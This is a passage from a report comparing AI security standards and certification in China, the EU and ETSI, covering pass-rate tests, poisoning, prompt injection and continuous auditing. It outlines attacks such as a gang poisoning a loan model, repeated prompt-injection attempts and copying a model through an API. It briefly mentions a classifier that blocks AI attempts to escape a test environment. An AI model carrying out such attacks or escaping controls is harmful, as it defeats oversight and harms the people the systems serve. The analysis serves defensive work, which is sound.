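| A source of training data | Assess it before collection and check the data afterwards | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
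| Training data as a whole, reviewed by people | 4,000 random items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data as a whole, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

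The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss them, and its answers still have to satisfy the content rules.

TC260-003 was formally a technical document, but it told providers to carry out these tests and submit the results when they registered a service with the regulator, so a company that needed approval had little choice but to comply. China then issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Like SP 800-53 in American agencies, it gets most of its force from a separate legal duty.

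For detailed security controls, both governments use documents that appear optional but become compulsory for a particular group, namely agencies in the United States and providers of public chatbots in China. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation that compares policy documents from 2017 to 2024, describes American governance as relying on voluntary frameworks and Chinese governance as relying on binding legislation. This usual contrast is broadly right about the laws but a little too simple for detailed controls.

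### What the Chinese numbers measure

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the tests in TC260-003 cover far more than attacks on AI systems. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice. The first group includes terrorism and pornography but also harm to the country's image, so a truthful answer about a political scandal could count as a failure.

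TC260-003 also addresses security in the narrower sense. For example, providers must separate the training environment from the live one and monitor inputs for malicious attacks. But these provisions have no pass rates, so an assessor has to judge whether a provider meets them, much as with a clause of EN 304 223.

The check on training data shows how little the numbers reveal about poisoning. Suppose 0.001% of the documents are poisoned, the share that Vassilev mentioned. With a random sample of 4,000:

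- expected number of poisoned documents in the sample = 4,000 × 0.00001 = 0.04
- chance of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 4%

Even if a reviewer drew a poisoned document and recognised it, the data would still pass, because the rule allows 80 bad items in 4,000. The software review covers far more data and would include about a tenth of the poisoned documents, but it checks for banned words and topics, which a poisoned document need not contain.

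The 90% pass rate for answers has a different weakness because it combines all the risks in one score. The test bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the others. Suppose a model gave an unacceptable answer to all 50 questions on one kind of discrimination, in a bank of 2,000. That would lower its score by only about 2.5 percentage points, so it could still pass easily if it did well on everything else. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this, though it would need more questions to give a reliable result.

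An average pass rate is also a poor guide to how a system will fare against an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. If a bank's assistant had a 95% chance of resisting each prompt injection, independent of the others, an attacker with 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. Copying the Chinese pass rates into a standard on prompt injection would therefore give buyers too much confidence. A useful test would also have to set how many attempts the attacker gets and what the assistant can do after an injection succeeds.

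### Comparing the two approaches

| | NIST's controls | TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Name a process or type of tool, and often leave thresholds to the organisation | Sets sample sizes and pass rates |
| Ease of checking | An assessor needs documents, interviews and tests | An official can check the counts quickly, but not the quality of the questions |
| Flexibility | Agencies tailor the controls, and firms choose among them | The same minimum numbers for every provider |
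| Room for abuse | Lenient thresholds and selective adoption | Easy questions and political censorship |

China's use of fixed numbers makes it easier for a provider to know when it has done enough. A start-up can plan how many reviewers it needs to read 4,000 documents, whereas its lawyers could spend months working out what "proportionate" protection requires. Fixed numbers also make it harder for a company to do almost nothing and call it a risk-based decision. But reading 4,000 documents is a large job for a firm that trains on 50,000 and a trivial one for a firm that trains on billions.

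The scores are also less objective than they look. Providers build their own question banks and can run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. Two companies could both report 93% even if one asked blunt questions that any filter would catch and the other hired people to trick its model. To get comparable scores, a regulator would need a hidden bank of common questions, and would have to keep replacing it so that companies could not train their models on the answers.

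NIST's approach depends more on the skill of the people who apply it. An agency with skilled staff can set a threshold that suits its own claims data and change it when fraudsters change their methods. An agency without them can copy a threshold from another system and still pass an assessment, because the assessor mainly checks that the agency does what it wrote down. Publishing typical thresholds for a few common uses, ideally in the overlays, would help agencies that lack skilled staff without binding the others.

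A firm that picks the easiest American controls leaves its own systems and customers less secure than they appear. The Chinese tests can do more serious harm, even when everyone follows them honestly, because a provider that meets the 95% refusal rate may be withholding political information from millions of users. Another government could instead use the same method of sampling, testing and counting to check for leaked personal data or forged payments, provided it published the list of risks and let outsiders challenge what counted as a failure.

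## The European Union route through law and harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act states in a few lines what a high-risk AI system must achieve, and private standards bodies write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. A company that follows the finished standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. By late 2026, a quality management standard had completed this process, but the cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

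### From Article 15 to a presumption of conformity

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Robustness mostly means coping with unintended errors and faults. The fifth paragraph requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

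These duties probably do not apply to the bank's fraud detector, but they do apply to the model that approves its loans. A gang could take out many small loans using the same odd combination of job and postcode, repay them all so that the model learns to treat that combination as low risk, and then apply for large loans. Article 15 requires the bank to guard against this but does not specify how much protection is appropriate.

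EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. The law sets "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to European standards.

| Step | Who acts | Progress on AI cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | European Parliament and Council | Article 15(5), adopted in 2024 |
| Standardisation request | European Commission | M/593 in May 2023, amended by M/613 in June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Draft numbered prEN 18282 |
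| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments and vote | Began on 7 May 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | May not take place |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Still to come |

The European Commission's amended standardisation request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate subjects, so a provider may need several standards to cover Article 15. Where applicable, the standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The Commission addressed the request only to CEN and CENELEC, and asked them to take ETSI's work into account "as appropriate".

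JTC 21 has existed since June 2021. In February 2026, the European Commission said seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. It was replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write the text.

The Commission then assesses each finished standard against a checklist. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

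A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it, and only for the legal requirements listed in an annex to the standard. Until the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard, the bank has to make its own case that its loan model's defences are appropriate.

### What the cybersecurity draft covers

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, follows the Act's five categories closely. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each category of problem, 25 in all. "Control" has a narrow meaning here, roughly limiting the damage over time.

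For example, the bank might prevent some of the gang's loans from poisoning the model by limiting how many records from linked borrowers enter the training data. It might detect the rest by looking for unusual clusters of promptly repaid loans, respond by suspending retraining, and resolve the problem by deleting the records and training again. It could control any remaining damage by requiring a human to approve large loans.

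The draft also covers attacks that Article 15 does not name. It defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the system, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants them in a document or web page that the system later reads. But it has only one short clause on threats to generative models, compared with five on each of the older categories.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". This is the draft's most ambitious claim. For the loan model, such a criterion might be that, after testers add 500 poisoned records to the training data, the model may approve no more than 1% of the fraudulent applications that use the planted pattern (the numbers are invented). Two assessors who ran this test would probably reach the same verdict.

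The draft probably contains few criteria as specific as that. It has clauses on adversarial testing, confidentiality, testing resistance to poisoning, and red teaming, which the UK government dropped from its code. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with parts of four other clauses. That leaves too little room for pass marks for every attack and type of system, so the clause more likely tells providers how to set and justify their own. CEN-CENELEC's free sample stops in the definitions, so anyone who wants to read the criteria has to buy the draft.

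The introduction also allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible, since defences that work for a loan model may not exist for a language model. It also means an assessor will sometimes have to judge an argument instead of a test result.

The draft takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act, as the probability and severity of harm, but a note on cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A bank that relied on the note could limit its assessment to its own losses, as it can under EN 304 223. CEN-CENELEC intends providers to use the results in their overall risk management under the Act. That should cover harm to loan applicants, but only if the security team has recorded it.

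### How the draft differs from EN 304 223

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | UK code, proposed by ETSI's members | Commission's request |
| Main scope | AI systems in general | High-risk AI systems, though others can use it |
| Conventional security | Included, such as access controls and backups | Outside the scope |
| Main addressees | Developers and system operators | Providers |
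| Resistance to attacks | One general requirement to withstand them | Measures and tests for each category of attack |
| Price | Free | Sold |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Possible, once the Commission cites it |

prEN 18282 and EN 304 223 overlap less than their titles suggest. A bank that followed only prEN 18282 could test its loan model thoroughly for poisoning and still leave the server that stores the model open to an ordinary break-in. CEN-CENELEC expects providers to address such risks through general security standards. EN 304 223 covers some general security measures, including asset inventories and supplier checks, so the bank has good reason to use both.

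Following EN 304 223 can still help the bank comply with the Act, because the bank's threat model, logs and test records are evidence about the system's security. But ETSI did not write the standard for the Act, so the bank itself has to explain how that evidence shows compliance with each part of Article 15(5), and an authority can disagree.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard on how organisations manage AI. The Commission decided that it was unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act understand risk, and in what their management systems are for.

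JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. The enquiry draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers. This is unusual, since quality in management standards normally has more to do with satisfying customers. ISO/IEC 42001 has a company manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas EN 18286 requires it to identify its legal duties, plan how to meet them, and address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

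EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 have enough in common for a company to reuse much of its work. EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider can build on an existing management system instead of running a second one. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, so a certificate for it is not proof of compliance.

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, on quality management, not to Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. If the bank followed the standard, its procedures could therefore be presumed to satisfy Article 17, but it would still have to prove that the loan model resists poisoning.

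### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC have repeatedly missed their deadlines. They reported significant delays in September 2024, and the amended request of June 2025 gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The cybersecurity draft was due to go out for enquiry that month but went out more than eight months late.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, already active in JTC 21, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Working groups would still see each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote.

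Skipping the formal vote saves time but somewhat reduces quality, because CEN and CENELEC hold over comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If a laboratory pointed out that a poisoning test gave different results each time, the first edition could still appear with that fault, and the Commission would then have to choose between citing a flawed standard and waiting for a better one. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote, as its catalogue entry records that one closed on 11 June 2026.

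| Document | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline AI security | Published, but outside the Commission's request |
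| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management | Published, but ruled unsuitable for Article 17 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first standard published to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 takes legal effect as a harmonised standard.

The delays also helped to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness, now have until 2 December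 2027. High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, has until August 2028.

Even the new timetable is fairly tight for cybersecurity. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it in April, and the bank will have less than eight months to test its loan model, fix any weaknesses and document the results. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so a further delay of seven weeks might force the Commission to renew the request.

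The Commission has alternatives if the standards come too late or turn out badly. It told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps. Article 41 of the Act also lets it write "common specifications", which give a similar presumption of conformity, but it had no plans to do so when it replied.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements, from routers to password managers. Some of these products are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. For example, a firm that sells loan-scoring software for banks to install has to comply with both laws. A bank that builds a model only for its own use does not sell a product, so of the two laws, only the AI Act applies to that model.

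To avoid duplication, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product that falls under both laws as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act under certain conditions. The product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply separately.

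The last condition matters because regular updates and secure default settings would do little to stop someone poisoning the loan-scoring model's training data. Under that condition, the software firm must still address poisoning, though it can include the evidence in a single declaration.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The first standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of support, and later ones will add requirements for particular types of product. Here too, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. ETSI has a formal role because the Commission sent its request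 to all three European standards organisations.

### Industry's weight on the committees

Critics object to leaving so much to private bodies. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, argued in a July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman that the people who write these standards should work in the open. It also said a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting.

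The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. This is hard to verify because the results are on a platform closed to the public, and the committee's own membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant to technology companies, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients.

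A headcount would not show who has influence, because a large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting, while a charity may have to choose which ones to join. The EU partly makes up for this with grants. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives about €1.37 million a year on average for all its work on standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation receives €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. These bodies clearly take part, but the Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

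Industry's presence is also well justified, because the engineers who build AI systems know which tests are feasible and companies are the main users of the standards. The Commission refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the more modest request to publish each expert's employer, which would exclude nobody. In an earlier letter to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding membership lists and minutes from the public.

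### Paying to read the law

The German standards body DIN sold the draft of EN 18286 at prices starting from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That would be a negligible expense for a bank, but a charity that wanted one standard on each of the ten subjects in the Commission's request would pay about €1,500 at that price.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had already challenged this practice over standards for other products. The Commission refused to release the texts, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. As Euronews (2024) reported, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024 and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

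The Commission reads the judgment as applying only to standards it has already cited, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. On that reading, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286 but not for prEN 18282. The distinction makes legal sense, but it means people get free access only when it is too late to influence the text. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body during the public enquiry, but they need access to the draft to comment usefully.

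The Commission's main argument for secrecy before citation is that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies need income to organise years of meetings, but ETSI publishes its standards free of charge, so selling them is not the only workable model.

### Value judgements, speed and the Commission's check

Some choices in a security standard require political or moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Making the loan model harder to fool, for example, may lead it to refuse more honest applicants. An engineer can measure both effects, but deciding how many honest people should lose a loan to prevent one fraud is a political or moral judgement that JTC 21 has no electoral mandate to make.

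The Commission's checklist does not resolve this difficulty, because drafters following it must avoid interpreting the law but also leave no room for arbitrary choices. They would be interpreting Article 15 if they set a number for "appropriate" security, but without a number each provider would make its own choice. Lawmakers could set the limits that depend most on value judgements and leave the test methods to engineers, though they would have to revise those limits as attacks changed.

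Defenders of the system also argue that committees should be able to update a technical text faster than Parliament can amend a law. The record for AI is poor so far. EN 18286 appeared more than three years after the first request, whereas the EU proposed and adopted the law postponing the high-risk rules in less than eight months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because changing dates is much easier than writing a standard. The argument may hold better for second editions, when the committee will already have a text to revise.

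The Commission's power to refuse citation is a more convincing safeguard. The Commission has already ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, and its review of the drafts in February 2025 found problems. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency.

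This power has practical limits because the Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. If it rejected the cybersecurity standard in the summer of 2027, providers would have only a few months to prepare without a standard. That prospect would put pressure on the Commission to accept a mediocre text, so its reviews during drafting may improve the standard more than its final decision does.

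## Testing and certifying an AI system against a security standard

EN 304 223 contains 72 provisions but few instructions for testing whether a system meets them, and ETSI adopted it before finishing the companion document on assessment. AI systems also keep changing after they are assessed, so the results can go out of date.

### What an assessor does

Suppose the bank sells its fraud scores to smaller lenders through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software query the model. One lender asks for an independent assessment against EN 304 223.

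The assessor and the bank first agree on what to examine. The assessment applies only to that, so an assessment of the fraud model does not cover the complaints assistant. Once the assessor has gathered the evidence, ISO/IEC 17065 requires someone else to review whether it is good enough to support a conclusion. The certifier then decides whether the bank conforms and issues a statement, which should name the system, its version and the date.

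### What an assessor can look up, test or only judge

| Provision of EN 304 223 | Main way to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a "clear and accessible" vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) | Look on the bank's website | Whether the policy is clear |
| Create, test and maintain an incident management plan (5.2.2-5) | Read the plan and the records of exercises | Whether the exercises were realistic |
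| Apply controls against attacks through an API, such as rate limits (5.2.2-2) | Send queries faster than the limit allows | Whether the limit is low enough |
| Put "proportionate protections" around confidential training data or weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Judge the bank's reasons | What counts as proportionate |
| Treat "major" updates as new versions and test them again (5.4.1-2, a recommendation) | Compare the update history with the test records | What counts as major |

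If the bank allows each lender 100 queries a minute, the assessor can send 150 in a minute and check that the system refuses 50. But a lender that stays within the limit can still send 144,000 queries a day. The assessor would have to try copying the model to find out whether that is enough to do it.

Developers can satisfy even a provision about testing with paperwork. ETSI requires them to test every system they release "as part of a security assessment process", but this provision sets no result that the system has to achieve, so a test report full of failures would satisfy it. The assessor would have to rely on the separate requirement to withstand attacks, which has no pass mark either.

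An assessor checking for "proportionate protections" can at least ask what the weights are worth, who can access them and which stronger protections the bank rejected. The answers make it easier to spot a careless decision.

### TS 104 216, the companion document

ETSI plans to provide guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223 in TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)". TS 104 216 was a late addition to the committee's work. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) did not include it among the committee's active and proposed projects in May 2025. In January 2026, after ETSI had adopted EN 304 223, WiredGov described TS 104 216 as "currently in development".

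ETSI's earlier work on connected consumer devices suggests how an AI system could be tested against a security standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* compares ETSI's method with the assessments in the then proposed AI Act. The manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets and supplies technical details for the tests. The laboratory checks whether the described design would meet each provision, and then whether the device behaves as described. For the bank's API, the laboratory would first examine the bank's explanation of its rate limit and then try to exceed it.

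This should work well for the provisions on access, records and updates. A test for "withstand adversarial AI attacks" will be harder to write, because the drafters would have to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate.

Certification also requires rules about the assessment itself. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2026) distinguishes between requirements, methods for checking them, and rules for a whole assessment scheme. EN 304 223 contains requirements, and TS 104 216 is meant to add methods. For buyers to be able to compare certificates, a scheme would also need rules on who may issue them, how long they last and when the issuer must withdraw them.

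### Certificates for processes and for products

iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a review of current practice, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons as possible objects of assessment. Most certificates now on offer for AI concern management systems.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the certificate leaves open |
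|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | Whether a model resists poisoning or evasion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a particular AI system is secure |
| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | Answers to a questionnaire and, at the higher level, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Much the same |
| EUCC, the EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme | A defined version of a product, including laboratory tests | Later versions and other configurations |

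An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether the bank has an AI policy, assesses the effects of its systems, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes. The bank can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it explains why. Certificates normally run for three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for the companies that do these audits, including what their auditors must know about AI. These requirements make the certificate more credible evidence of good management, but the auditor still doesn't have to attack the fraud model.

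The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched its scheme in October 2025. The lower level is a self-assessment that the company publishes. This has some value because customers can read the answers and hold the company to them in a contract. The higher level adds a check of the answers but still relies on ISO/IEC 42001 for the outside audit.

EUCC is closer to what most people think of as product certification. It builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. The manufacturer defines the product's boundaries and the threats it should resist, and a laboratory examines the design and tries to break the product's security. Under the AI Act, a system certified under such a scheme can be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. But a laboratory can spend months evaluating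 one version of a smart card, so this approach would be hard to apply to a fraud model that the bank retrains every month.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses on the Act's list, including creditworthiness | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
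| Biometrics, without such standards or with only part of them applied | A notified body |
| AI in a product with its own EU safety law | Whoever that law requires |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. The bank does not need one for its loan model. It checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration of conformity. It can do this even without a harmonised standard. No outsider has to test the model before the bank uses it, though authorities can investigate later.

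The delay in standards therefore matters more to a company that sells face recognition. The company cannot choose self-assessment unless harmonised standards (or common specifications from the Commission) cover all the relevant requirements. Until they do, it has to find a notified body, which must decide for itself what "appropriate" cybersecurity means.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act's risk classification neglects risks specific to AI because it relies on other product laws. AI that serves as a product's safety component counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers may have let manufacturers assess a machine themselves because its mechanical dangers were small, before anyone thought of controlling it with a model that an attacker can mislead. Jacobs and colleagues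 also question whether several of the procedures taken from those laws suit AI systems.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to these assessments for use until harmonised standards are available. The guide is not binding, so a provider that follows it still has to defend its own choices.

### Systems that change after the audit

If an assessor tests the fraud model in January and the bank retrains it in February, the lenders will soon be using a version that nobody outside the bank has examined. With monthly retraining, an annual audit would cover one version in twelve. A notified body's certificate for a system on the AI Act's list can last up to four years, long enough for 48 monthly versions.

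The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption is sensible because nobody could arrange a full assessment every month, but it means the assessor approves a retraining plan without seeing the data that future customers will supply. A gang could poison the loan model through a retraining process that the bank had described accurately. Cadzow made a similar point about AI security in general, saying that checking integrity will be less straightforward because "the data is always changing".

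ETSI (2026) concluded that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" and published TS 104 008, a method for continuously auditing an AI system's quality, safety, transparency, governance and security. TS 104 008 does not cite EN 304 223, which was written by a different ETSI committee. The bank could still use the method for EN 304 223, but it would have to translate the standard's provisions into measurements itself.

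### How continuous auditing works

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) begins with scoping, in which the firm gathers the laws, standards, company policies and customer demands that apply to one system. If these conflict, law takes priority, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy.

The firm then breaks these demands into quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias. It identifies the risks under each dimension, writes requirements that address them, and gives every requirement a metric, a threshold where one applies, and a schedule. It records all of this in a file that both people and software can read.

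From then on, the process is mostly automated. Software collects logs, model weights and data samples, takes the measurements and compares them with the thresholds. A new cycle can start on a schedule, after an update or in response to an event such as a security anomaly. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. If they do not, the auditor revokes or adjusts the status, and the firm makes corrections, which are tested in the next cycle.

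Firms can use the results to assess themselves, give them to an outside assessor, or use them to support a certificate. In the most automated version, which ETSI calls a "living certificate", a certification body's software reads the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke the certificate. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying its decision rules correctly. A firm can also include a supplier's conformity status in its own audit, which would help the bank if it built its fraud model on another company's model.

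ETSI expects later harmonised standards to require continuous assessment, but acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly mandate it. To be assessed this way, a firm needs people who understand both AI and auditing, equipment for continuous monitoring, and a named owner for each system's risks. A large bank could meet these requirements, but they are probably out of reach for the small firms that most need help with assessment.

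The assessed firm also keeps a lot of control. It chooses the scope, metrics and thresholds, and runs the software that measures them. An outside assessor verifies or accepts those choices "where applicable", and in a self-assessment the firm reviews itself. ETSI requires reasons for each threshold, but also lets the firm accept a risk, which removes that risk from the assessment. If the bank accepted the risk that a patient lender could copy its model, it could report "conformant" every week without measuring that risk.

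### A worked example: leaked personal data

One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers will appear in its answers or logs.

| Step | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Prevent readable personal data in outputs and logs, based on EU data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act |
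| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Schedule | Weekly, and whenever the company deploys a new version |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data |
| Threshold | No more than 0.5% |
| Measurement | A language model that finds names, plus a search for patterns such as phone numbers |
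| Records | Keep results for 180 days |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, so the system is "conformant" |

An auditor could trace the 0.3% result back to the legal duty, which is a big improvement on a policy that merely promises to respect privacy. But the threshold is weaker than the requirement, which allows no readable personal data. ETSI explains that zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. In a hypothetical month with 100,000 outputs and log entries, a 0.3% result would mean 300 detections. The report would look the same whether these were all false alarms or all real leaks.

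The score also depends on the scanner, because one that misses more leaks gives the company a better score. If the scanner raised no false alarms but found only half of the real leaks, the true rate would be 0.6%, above the limit. ETSI requires firms to identify sources of uncertainty like this one, but the example report doesn't mention any.

Averages and samples can also mislead. If weekly volumes were equal, three weeks at 0.1% and one at 0.9% would average 0.3%, and the monthly figure would not show the bad week. If the company scanned a random sample of 1,000 items and found personal data in three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.9%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit.

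In ETSI's other example, a sales-forecasting model has a drift index of 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. Its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has about a week to retrain it on recent data. Retraining is a reasonable remedy when shoppers' tastes have changed, but not when an attacker has poisoned the data.

### Which rules software can enforce on an agent

Continuous auditing detects a failure after it has happened. AI agents can move money or change records, so it is often better for software to check an action before the agent takes it. Some of the 2026 work described earlier moves toward such checks, including the scanner Aviv and colleagues built for payment agents and the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to escape a test environment.

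ETSI offers a useful test of which rules could become such controls. A rule must translate into practical steps, and it must either contain something measurable or allow someone to derive it. Applied to the bank's complaints assistant, the test gives mixed results:

| Rule | What software can do | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval for payments above £500 | Block the payment until a person approves it | Whether that person read the request |
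| Use only the permissions the job needs | Refuse tools that are not on a list | Which tools belong on the list |
| Do not reveal personal data | Scan each reply before sending it | Leaks that the scanner misses |
| Treat customers fairly | Compare outcomes across many cases | Whether one particular refusal was fair |
| Keep protections proportionate | Very little | What is proportionate |

Rules about a single, well-defined action are the easiest to enforce. Rules about sequences are harder because the software has to keep track of earlier actions, such as whether the agent changed a customer's phone number before releasing a payment. Rules about fairness and proportionality are hard to enforce because people have to agree on what those terms mean before anyone can program them. A firm can choose a number to represent fairness, but the software will then enforce that number even where it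 measures fairness wrongly.

Human oversight is particularly easy to reduce to a formality. If an AI assistant sends an employee 400 approval requests a day, the log may show 400 approvals and no violations, even if the employee stopped reading the requests after the first 20.

### When certificates attract the wrong firms

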